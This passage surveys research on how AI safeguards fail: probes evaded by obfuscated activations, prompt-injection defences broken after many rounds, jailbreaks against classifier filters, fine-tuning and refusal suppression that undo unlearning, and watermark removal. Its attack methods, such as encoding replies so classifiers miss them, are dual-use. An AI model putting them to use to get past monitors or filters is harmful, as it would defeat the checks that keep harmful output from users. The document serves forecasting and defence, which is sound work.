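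Because the probe runs beside the model, an attacker has to get a harmful answer and also keep the probe's score low while the model writes it. The operator can retrain the probe without changing the model, and can keep its scores secret. But anyone who has downloaded the model can leave the probe out, whereas circuit breakers are part of the weights.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) tested monitors in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*. With thresholds set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless text, the better probes caught at least 90% of existing jailbreaks of a typical type. The team then designed attacks to fool both the probe and the model. The share caught often fell from 100% to 0%, while the model still gave harmful answers about 90% of the time.

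They also had the defender retrain the monitor after each successful attack, using every attack so far, before the attacker tried again. The retrained monitor caught all the old attacks, but after more than 70 rounds the attacker could still find a new one. The model can evidently represent a harmful answer in very many ways, and in this experiment learning to recognise the known ones did not noticeably protect against the next. The team could not rule out that a much longer contest would eventually favour the defender.

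Circuit breakers seem to share the weakness. When Bailey and colleagues broke a model protected by circuit breakers, the attack also got past several monitors it had not targeted. The researchers suggest that circuit breakers work as a sort of hidden harm detector, so an attack that evades the hidden detector may also evade a visible one.

These results still leave monitors on hosted models fairly well placed. The strongest attacks fed numbers directly into the model, which requires access to its weights. The text version needed the model's output probabilities and the monitor's score, was less effective, and had to start afresh for each request. The team tried to find a single text that would work on every request but failed. Evading the monitor could also make the model worse at its task, as when it made more mistakes writing database queries. An attacker who wants help with something difficult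 may therefore get past the monitor but receive a poor answer.

### Sudden failure after a long quiet period

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) recorded how defences fail over time. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. They gave a model three secrets, such as a password, and told an attacking model to extract them. In each of up to 500 rounds, the attacker sent ten messages, studied the replies and revised its approach. Each reply got a score from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed.

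Five defences that the researchers tested separately reached a score of 0.9 or more:

| Defence | Round in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Repeating the rules at the start and end | 277 |

In each case the attacker's score stayed near zero for most of that time, then jumped to at least 0.9 in a single round. By round 240, the fourth defence had faced 2,400 attacks without a serious leak, but it failed seven rounds later.

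Failure can come this suddenly because the attacker is looking for one framing that works. The attacker may learn something from each failed attempt, but the score doesn't rise until the search succeeds. Nasr and colleagues saw the same pattern with Data Sentinel. Their attacking model did badly at first, had a few partial successes and then improved very quickly. Against other defences, it progressed more smoothly. In the Swept AI tests, too, one model with no added defence, Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed in steps over 300 rounds.

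A quiet period is therefore evidence about the attacks that people have already tried. It puts a limit on how easy the next break can be, and the limit gets tighter as the attempts add up, but it gives no warning that a break is close. Of the five defences, two were still standing after 100 rounds, and neither lasted another 200. (Each of the five had only one long run, so the exact rounds depend partly on luck.)

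Small leaks may be a better warning than how long a defence has gone unbroken. In a separate trial of 25 rounds, all five defences had already leaked something, usually fragments of the hidden instructions. But small leaks don't always lead to large ones. A combination of defences leaked fragments 23 times in 5,000 attacks but never anything more serious. For Fable 5, the nearest equivalents are the two narrow jailbreaks from the prize competition and the UK institute's partial success. A forecaster should count these as evidence even though none was a universal jailbreak.

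Two configurations never leaked in six runs of 500 rounds. Both included a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. The scoring also looked for exact matches, so if the model had spelled a password backwards, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their result supports using such a filter against word-for-word leaks, which it is almost guaranteed to stop, but does not show whether it stops disguised ones.

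### The rising cost of a universal jailbreak

The best evidence that safeguards are improving comes from hosted systems, where the defender can hide the classifiers and replace them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which used one classifier to screen the user's messages and another to screen the model's replies. Both were trained on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules about what to block.

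Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic describe how attackers got around this. Some broke a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others got the model to reply in a kind of code that looked innocent to a classifier that could not see the question. Both methods could make the model less useful. One such attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The researchers took the large gap between the two results to suggest that attackers could find methods that reduced the model's performance less.

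Anthropic then built three new versions. The first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each reply together with the question. The second added a classifier that uses less compute, screens everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. The third uses a probe for the first screening and has the same basic design as the safeguard on Fable 5.

Anthropic paid outside testers to try to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

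| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier for both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Taken together, the newer versions are probably better. They had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. The numbers are too small to show that the last version is the best. At the old rate, its 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments along the way. The last version is more clearly an improvement in convenience, since it blocked 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38%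 for the original system.

Paid testers made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme found several, using automated tools and a lot of effort. This matters for forecasting because a safeguard can survive a bounty even though better-equipped people can break it. For the version with a probe, Cunningham and colleagues report only the bounty result, from about 1,700 hours of testing.

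Government testers have also found that safeguards are taking longer to break. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute says it found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also compares two leading models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the earlier model and more than 7 hours to get them from the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

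That ratio comes from only two models, and the two tests measured somewhat different things. The experts used an already public jailbreak on the earlier model, so the 10 minutes exclude the work of discovering it, but they had to invent one for the later model. A forecaster shouldn't treat the 40-fold rise as a rate that will repeat every six months.

Systems of about the same age also differ widely. The UK AI Security Institute found that some recent models fell to simple, widely available jailbreaks while others took specialists many hours to break. Even within one model, harmful answers were often much easier to get on subjects other than biology. Open-weight models were about as quick to break as the worst-defended hosted ones. More capable models were not noticeably safer. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in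 how well it resisted attack. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work the developer had done on the safeguards, so a forecaster needs to know who built a safeguard and what it covers, as well as when it came out.

In the institute's 2026 test of Fable 5, more than two days of work produced no universal jailbreak. This result is consistent with the pattern, though the test covered hacking rather than biology.

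### Newer models are not always harder to break

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tests how well three Anthropic models resist cheap automated attacks. Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 first and added Fable 5.1 a few months later. The attacks used 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judges, each a language model from a different company, agreed that it was.

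Old tricks such as encoding the request or wrapping it in a role-play template succeeded in less than 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts per model on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Two other methods were tried on all three models. One makes a single attempt with a persuasive rephrasing of the request, and the other searches through many rephrasings, using the model's replies to guide the search.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
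|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Persuasion only | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Search only | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

The newest model did worst. Fable 5 led under search mostly because it did not reply to 44% of the attempts. When it did reply, search broke it nearly as often as it broke Opus 4.8. Under persuasion, by contrast, Fable 5.1 remained far weaker than Fable 5 even when Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply.

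The size of the decline is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have inflated its figures, and has not repeated the Fable 5 test with that attacker. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges must agree, although Fable 5 ranked best at every threshold. The tests did not model the full set of filters and monitoring around a commercial product, and each success is a harmful answer to one request rather than a universal jailbreak.

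A developer's record with one model is weak evidence about the next, and success rates can fall for some subjects while rising for others. Under search, the success rate for requests that endanger children fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, while the rate for economic and other crime rose from 2.9% to 11.3%.

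## Collecting the record: unlearning and tamper-resistant training

A safeguard built into an open-weight model has to survive changes to the model's weights. Attackers can repeat a failed attack as often as they like without the developer seeing. Fine-tuning is the most studied attack, but they can also prune the network, merge it with another model or edit its activations while it runs.

Since enough retraining undoes any safeguard, a claim that one will last is a claim about how much retraining it takes to undo it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare such a claim to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. For language models, durability is usually measured in fine-tuning steps.

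Most of these experiments measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions test expert knowledge closely related to the dangerous material but don't include the material itself. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Llama 3 8B, the model in many of the tests below, scores 70.5% on the biology questions with no safeguard. A successful safeguard lowers that to about 25% and keeps it there while an attacker fine-tunes the model.

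### How the two methods work

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) appeared in 2024, in the same paper as WMDP. The developer collects a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of ordinary text, and picks a random direction u. Let h be the original model's activations on a piece of text and h′ those of the model in training. Training minimises

‖h′ − c·u‖² on the forget set, plus α‖h′ − h‖² on the retain set

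where c and α are constants. Hazardous text then produces activations that carry little meaning for the rest of the network, so the model answers at close to chance. On ordinary text, the activations hardly change. The method is a relative of circuit breakers, which turn the activations away from their old direction instead of towards a random one.

TAR (tampering attack resistance) adds a simulated attacker. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that has already been through a form of unlearning similar to RMU. They then repeat the following steps 750 times:

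1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the attacked copy predicts such text.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would have left the copy guessing.
4. Keep the original's activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

In symbols, training minimises

λ₁ × (average of L after an attack) + λ₂ × (damage on ordinary text)

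where L is low when the attacked copy spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next words, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. An older method had simply maximised the attacker's error. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered.

TAR is a form of adversarial training in which the attacks change a model's weights instead of an image's pixels. Adversarial training had held up better than any other image defence in the record that lacked a proof of robustness, so in 2024 there was some reason to expect TAR to last.

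### What happened to TAR

The TAR preprint first appeared in August 2024. In the September version, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They had tried 28 attacks, most of 1,000 steps and some of 5,000, and the average biology score afterwards was 31.3%. They also disclosed that two attacks had worked, both using a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

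In December 2024, Qi and colleagues published a re-evaluation. The team came from Princeton and Google and included Carlini. They kept to the original threat model and attacked the weights that TAR's authors had released, but varied the conditions of the test:

- Random seed. They ran three of the original attacks five times each. TAR's authors had reported that two of these failed completely and that the other reached a score of about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of each attack scored over 60%.
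- Software. A widely used training program made the attacks steadier and generally more successful than the TAR team's own code.
- Training schedule. A small change to the size of the updates over the course of the attack made it succeed consistently.
- Question format. The first release of TAR scored about 25% in the standard format, but over 45% when the testers put the same questions as a chat message and read the whole answer. A second release fixed this, but it reacted badly to harmless biology questions.
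- Data. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which TAR was supposed to leave alone, also restored most of the biology score.

The retain-set result is the most informative, because harmless text cannot have taught the model hazardous biology, so the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. Qi and colleagues also found that some of the original attacks had probably failed because the first few updates were so large that they wrecked the attacker's copy of the model. The gentler schedule avoided this. TAR's strength seems to have come at least partly from the kind of early disruption that its authors had tried to get beyond.

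Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) published the final paper at ICLR under the same title. They cite the re-evaluation, thank several of the people who did it, and claim resistance to "hundreds of steps".

| | September 2024 version | ICLR 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed resistance | Thousands of steps | Hundreds of steps |
| Attacks in the biology test | 28 | 26 |
| Usual length of an attack | 1,000 steps | 500 steps |
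| Average score after attack, TAR | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| Average score after attack, RMU | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| Score with no safeguard | 70.5% | 70.5% |

The attacks in the final paper were usually half as long, yet they recovered more knowledge from both methods. An attacker's training method evidently matters at least as much as the length of training, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of what a safeguard has withstood.

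Averages are also the wrong summary, because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. Of the 26 attacks in the final paper, 18 left TAR at 30% or below, two reached 43% and 44%, and six exceeded 50%. The best attack reached 68%, almost the score of the undefended model. TAR also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 67.3% to 54.7%.

The claim that TAR withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps lasted about four months before attacks of 1,000 steps disproved it. The smaller claim is true of most of the attacks tried in the TAR paper.

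Qi and colleagues had similar results with RepNoise, another defence, which pushes harmful activations towards noise. In the original paper's tests, the defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after being fine-tuned on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues reran the same attack with the examples in a different random order, the model sometimes became as harmful as an undefended one. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also restored much of its willingness to answer harmful questions.

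### Tests of ordinary unlearning

RMU was not built to resist fine-tuning and does not resist it. In the final TAR paper, the 26 attacks raised its average biology score from 31.2% to 64.9%, undoing about 86% of the unlearning. Every attack left the score at 54% or higher. The attacks also raised the average score of LLMU, another team's unlearning method, from 29.9% to 61.3%, though two of them failed. Tamirisa and colleagues had an interest in showing that older methods were weak, but several had also helped create RMU.

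Qi and colleagues point to work by Jakub Łucki and others, also from 2024, which found that other unlearning methods left the information in the model too. A 2025 comparison led by Zora Che found that circuit breakers resisted tampering best among the methods it tested. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Che's team, like Qi's, found TAR weak against fine-tuning and damaging to the model's fluency. It adds that methods applied after the main training had struggled to resist more than a few dozen fine-tuning steps. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and found that models treated with RMU began to relearn it almost as soon as fine-tuning started.

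### How far to discount a claimed number of steps

Casper and colleagues found that authors reported results in the thousands or tens of thousands while outsiders got several hundred, which looks like a ten- to hundredfold reduction. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) restates the comparison with both figures in steps.

Casper and colleagues, however, counted the authors' claims in examples, and a single training step usually processes a batch of examples. Most of Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR used batches of 64. At that rate, 10,000 examples take about 160 steps, which is no more than outsiders found. But the outsiders' figure of several hundred steps is for the best defences, and they have undone most methods within dozens of steps.

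The two defences that Qi and colleagues re-tested allow a cleaner comparison. TAR's resistance fell from the thousands of steps first reported to hundreds, about a tenfold drop. RepNoise's fell from 10,000 harmful examples to 100 harmless ones, a hundredfold drop. Dividing the originally reported figure by ten is therefore a reasonable start, as long as the forecast leaves a substantial chance that the true resistance is close to zero.

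This discount comes from safeguards that developers added after the main training, mostly on models of around 8 billion parameters. It is not direct evidence about filters on hosted models, whose robustness isn't measured in fine-tuning steps. It also matters less in practice if thousands of steps cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues warn they may, because almost any attacker could then afford either the claimed or the discounted number.

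### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because teams had been testing their own defences in different ways. They took 21 open-weight models, five of them versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, and tried nine kinds of tampering on each. For every pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. A result counted only if the tampered model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test, because a compliant model that has lost its knowledge is of little use to an attacker.

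They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (refused or useless) to 1 (fully helpful). At least one attack raised every model above 0.74. Six different kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84, so an attacker did not need to pick the right one. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made the models somewhat more likely to help with harmful requests. In smaller trials, a model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, so the weakness is not confined to small models.

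TAR did best among the five published defences, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, the model trained with TAR scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. The team then applied each of seven defences, including TAR, to three models. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks without making the model much less useful.

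Together with RMU, LLMU and RepNoise, that makes thirteen different defences, none of which held against an attacker who could choose the method. It would be unfair to call all thirteen broken, because some of the papers claimed protection only against weaker attacks. One of these defences, Booster, did well against a weaker attack. When the attack was limited to 64 steps and 2% of its data was harmful, a carefully tuned Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster may therefore be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and can limit what customers do, but it is not much use against somebody who has downloaded the model.

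TamperBench tests whether a model still refuses requests but does not test what knowledge it retains, so it is weaker evidence about unlearning. It also reports results only at the end of an attack. *TamperTest*, a framework presented at ICLR 2026, measures a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and combines the measurements into one score. This comes closer to recording how long a safeguard lasts. Like TamperBench, TamperTest revealed failures in existing defences.

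### Tampering without training

Two papers from 2026 give reason to doubt that fine-tuning steps are the right thing to count. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports two ways to get harmful answers, without any training, from models safeguarded against fine-tuning. One suppresses the model's internal tendency to refuse, and the other writes the start of its answer. Both work because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. The paper also proposes a defence that includes the suppression attack in training.

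*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, from the ICML conference, tested three models with similar methods. One had a safeguard meant to make it destroy itself under harmful fine-tuning, and another had safety built into its main training. Harmful responses rose substantially in both.

These safeguards failed after zero fine-tuning steps. If a paper claimed only that its safeguard resists fine-tuning, this result does not refute it. But an attacker who wants an answer will probably try easier methods first, so a forecast based only on fine-tuning steps will overestimate how long the safeguard protects a model.

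### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead remove dangerous text from the data before training the model. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology, using a program that searched each document for words on a list of suspicious terms. The stricter version of the filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the main training data. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

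The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, so that the models differed only in their data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biological text. That was over ten times as much as models with circuit breakers or a related method could withstand, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of each model's training text.

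The tenfold advantage depends on how the developer filters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo the removal of individual tokens as to undo RMU. For the removal of whole documents, which is what O'Brien and colleagues did, the ratio was only 1.5. (Those models had 1.8 billion parameters and the knowledge was medical.)

These figures all come from the people who built the filters. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues published a second-party test of O'Brien and colleagues' models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Rosati also led the work on RepNoise. An attacker can rewrite some of a network's weights so that every output stays the same but fine-tuning changes those weights at a different speed. The rewrite takes little compute and needs no data. The team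 used it to make the filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered one learn more slowly.

| Model | Score on questions used in the attack | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rewriting closed the whole gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the questions used in the attack, and about 60% of it on new ones. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. Three runs of 293 steps each are limited evidence for this, because scores varied by several points between runs and the original claim went up to 10,000 steps. But the result shows that the original attack was not the best one available, as with TAR.

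They also proved, more generally, that a model may relearn a topic quickly even if it contains no information about it. They constructed an example that did so in a single step.

Developers may be able to strengthen the protection that data filtering gives. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also trained the model to do badly on the unwanted subject throughout its main training. With a model of 1 billion parameters, undoing both measures took over 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. That figure is self-reported and dates from November 2026, so it should be discounted like other recent, self-reported results.

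### Why filtering may belong in a different class

When a developer suppresses knowledge after training, an attacker only has to recover it. Training on harmless text or switching off the model's tendency to refuse can be enough, and once somebody has found an easy method, everyone else can use it. If the material was filtered out before training, these methods can recover only what the filter missed. The attacker has to supply the rest by finding suitable text and paying to train the model on it.

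That is a good reason not to apply the record of the thirteen defences directly to filtering, but it doesn't show that filtering lasts. Only a few people have tested filtering, and the test by Rosati and colleagues went partly against it. The separate class is also narrower than "anything done during pretraining". According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply, or for some very specialised topics. They also cite a finding that filtering did little for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned for harm before release. Attack and defence in hacking draw on much the same knowledge, so it is unclear whether a developer can filter out one and keep the other.

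Filtering also does not stop an attacker who has the withheld data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a protein model that did worse on viruses after its developers withheld some training data. After further training on that data, the filtered model showed no measurable gap from the unfiltered one.

Often the attacker does not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example by a search tool. Adding circuit breakers helped against this, but none of the defences they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the information.

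## Collecting the record: watermarks

A watermark does not make a model refuse any request. An attacker can defeat it by changing the output until the detector misses the mark, copying the mark onto something else, or using another model.

### How the marks work

A language model often has several equally good options for the next word. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Normally a random number decides between them, but with a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words decide instead. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether a passage matches the choices the key would produce more closely than chance would explain. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

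KGW, a much-studied scheme from 2023, is easier to put into numbers. Before each word, the key places part of the vocabulary on a "green" list, and the model leans slightly towards green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a text of T words with g green ones scores

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

A 200-word text would contain about 100 green words by chance alone. With 144 green words, the score is 6.2, which fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would reach. With 112, the score is 1.7, which about one in 22 would reach. Short texts are hard to judge because they contain few word choices. Exact answers and computer code are also hard to judge because they leave the model little freedom to choose its words.

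Pictures have more room for a mark, since people do not see small changes in pixels. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of neural networks from Google DeepMind. One adds a faint pattern to a finished picture, and the other looks for it. A version for outside partners can also hide a 136-bit message, for instance to identify the model. Other schemes mark the picture as the generator makes it. Tree-Ring (2023) puts a pattern into the random noise the generator starts from, and its detector runs the process backwards to recover the noise. In every case the detector produces a score, and the operator picks a threshold that keeps false alarms rare.

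### Removal, forgery and avoidance

Removal means altering marked content so that the detector misses the mark, without spoiling the content. Forgery means putting the mark on content the model did not produce, perhaps to blame its developer for a fake.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites research showing that watermarks resistant to removal are easier to forge. If a text mark survives light editing, for example, someone can change a few words to reverse the meaning of a marked answer, and the detector will still attribute it to the model. Google tries to prevent one kind of forgery by making each SynthID pattern depend on its picture, so that a pattern lifted from one picture should not work on another. In April 2026 a software developer claimed to be able to strip SynthID marks and insert them elsewhere. Weatherbed's article *Has Google's AI watermarking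 system been reverse-engineered?* answers its title question "Kind of, but not really" and reports that Google denied the claim.

Avoiding a watermark takes no skill, because a user can choose a system that does not add one. The blogger mvidmar cites an analysis of 50 widely used AI systems in which only 38% had adequate watermarking. Even a developer that marks its output may leave gaps. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older Claude models may not carry the mark reliably when a user changes certain settings. Avoidance does not break a scheme, because a scheme covers only the models that use it, but it limits what even an unbreakable mark could achieve.

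### The 2024 removal challenge

The largest public test of image watermarks was a competition at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. Ding, An and colleagues report 2,722 submissions from 298 teams in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*. In one track the teams knew nothing about the marks, and in the other they knew which methods the organisers had used but not the settings. The five best teams in each track removed the marks from at least 89% of the pictures on average while keeping the visual quality high.

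Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, describe how their team won both tracks of the contest. They removed 95.7% of the marks in the track where the watermarking methods were secret and 96.3% in the track where they were known, so secrecy gave almost no protection against the best attackers. Each track had 300 pictures, and teams could check their results up to five times a day. The known methods were variants of Tree-Ring and StegaStamp, a scheme from 2020. Preparing the main tool against StegaStamp took under two hours on one professional graphics card. A trivial edit that needed no AI removed the Tree-Ring variant, though Tree-Ring's inventors had called it far more robust than the marks then in use.

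### SynthID on pictures

SynthID is the most important case because so many people use it. By May 2026 Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026), and OpenAI had begun to put the same mark on its images.

UnMarker, an attack published by academic researchers in 2025, cut SynthID's detection rate from 100% to about 21%, according to Blockchain.News' *Google SynthID Watermark Under Fire* (2026). In a wider test in August 2026, Cao, Li and colleagues tried nine attacks, two of them their own, on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 (*MarkNull*, 2026). Eight attacks removed all 20 watermarks and the ninth removed none.

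The ninth attack passes the picture through a simple compression network. Gowal and colleagues had tested SynthID against off-the-shelf attacks of this type and made it resistant to them. As with the image classifiers and jailbreak filters, SynthID withstood the attack its developers had prepared for but failed against the others.

Eight of the nine attacks succeeded, but they differed widely in how much they reduced quality. On a combined score where higher is better, the successful attacks ranged from 1.21, which means serious damage, to 3.87. The best of them came close to the failed attack's 4.07, so an attacker who picks well loses little quality.

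Twenty pictures is a small sample, but 20 successes out of 20 would be unlikely (under 5%) if the true rate were below 86%. The team's check for marks is a bigger weakness. Google's detector is not public, so they used the Gemini app instead. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that the app combines a check for the mark with its own reasoning. Still, the app found the mark in all 20 pictures from the failed attack, so it could evidently detect marks that were present.

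### Text marks and rewriting

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes a general attack that defeated three text watermarking schemes and two image schemes. The team asked GPT-4 to compare the results with the watermarked originals on a scale from −1 (original strongly preferred) to +1. The averages for text were between −0.07 and −0.09.

Paraphrasing by a language model is simpler and works about as well. *VOW* (2026) reports that none of the schemes it evaluated remained reliably detectable after GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, rewrote the text. Anthropic says that light editing probably leaves some of Claude's watermark and that a complete rewrite removes it.

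Two tests of SynthID-Text from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of 59 texts. In *Vaporizer* (2026), the best paraphrasing attack succeeded on only 14%. Much of the gap probably comes from how each test defined success. *Vaporizer* required a detection score below 0.5, which is roughly the average for unmarked text, so even an attack that erased the watermark completely would count as a success only about half the time. The forensic test may overstate how easily paraphrasing removes the watermark. It used an open-source version of SynthID-Text that had detected only 20% of the marked texts before paraphrasing, so many of the 59 watermarks may have been faint. The same version also flagged 5.4% of human texts as AI output.

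A forecaster should not count every advertised watermark remover as a break. Within days of Anthropic's announcement that it would mark Claude's text, removal tools spread across the web, one with over 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026), many only strip metadata or hidden characters. Claude's mark uses neither, so these tools do not remove it.

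| Scheme | Published | Outside test | Effect on the mark | Quality afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW (text) | 2023 | Zhang and colleagues, November 2023 | Average z from 6.2 to 1.6 | Slightly worse |
| Unigram (text) | 2023 | Zhang and colleagues, November 2023 | Average z from 8.2 to 1.5 | Slightly worse |
| EXP (text) | 2023 | Zhang and colleagues, November 2023 | Average z from 3.5 to 0.7 | Slightly worse |
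| SynthID-Text | 2024 | *Vaporizer*, May 2026 | 14% removed | – |
| SynthID-Text | 2024 | *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, July 2026 | 98% of detected marks removed | Meaning kept |
| Stable Signature (image) | 2023 | Zhang and colleagues, November 2023 | Chance of a false alarm at the average score from 0.0006% to 6% | Slightly worse |
| StegaStamp and Tree-Ring variants (image) | 2020 and 2023 | Shamshad and colleagues, 2024 challenge | 96% removed | High |
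| Tree-Ring (image) | 2023 | Cao and colleagues, August 2026 | 57% removed | High |
| SynthID-Image | 2023 | UnMarker, 2025 | About 79% removed | Visibly worse |
| SynthID-Image | 2023 | Cao and colleagues, August 2026 | 100% removed by eight of nine attacks | From poor to high |

All eight schemes failed at least one outside test of removal, so the base rate of failure is 100% for the claim that a capable attacker cannot remove the mark. Testers tend to pick well-known schemes with public code, so this is not a random sample. The most likely exception is SemStamp, which marks the meaning of whole sentences instead of single words. According to the 2026 survey, it survives paraphrasing but requires extra computing.

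### The impossibility argument

Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem about "strong" watermarks, meaning marks that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without badly damaging the content. They showed that such marks cannot exist if two assumptions hold:

1. The attacker can judge quality, at least well enough to tell whether a new answer is as good as the marked one.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and a chain of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

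Suppose the marked answer is an essay. The attacker changes a phrase, keeps the change if the essay is no worse, and repeats. After enough changes the essay no longer depends on where it started, just as a well-shuffled pack of cards no longer depends on its original order. It therefore has no connection with the secret key either. The detector can flag such an essay only by a false alarm, and a usable detector rarely gives false alarms. The attacker succeeds with a probability of about

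(1 − e) × (1 − d)

where e is the false-alarm rate and d measures how much the essay still depends on its starting point. If both are 1%, the attack works 98% of the time.

This attacker does not need the key, the name of the scheme or a model as good as the marked one. In the experiments on text, a much weaker model proposed the changes. When that model wrote 40 texts on its own, GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked model's version every time, so the weaker model's writing ability does not explain the good quality of the text after the attack.

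Either assumption can fail. An attacker with a weak judge might miss a mistake that an edit introduces into a contract or a proof. Zhang and colleagues reply that checking is usually easier than writing, and that an attacker can ask the watermarked model to grade the answers. They expect this to get easier as models improve.

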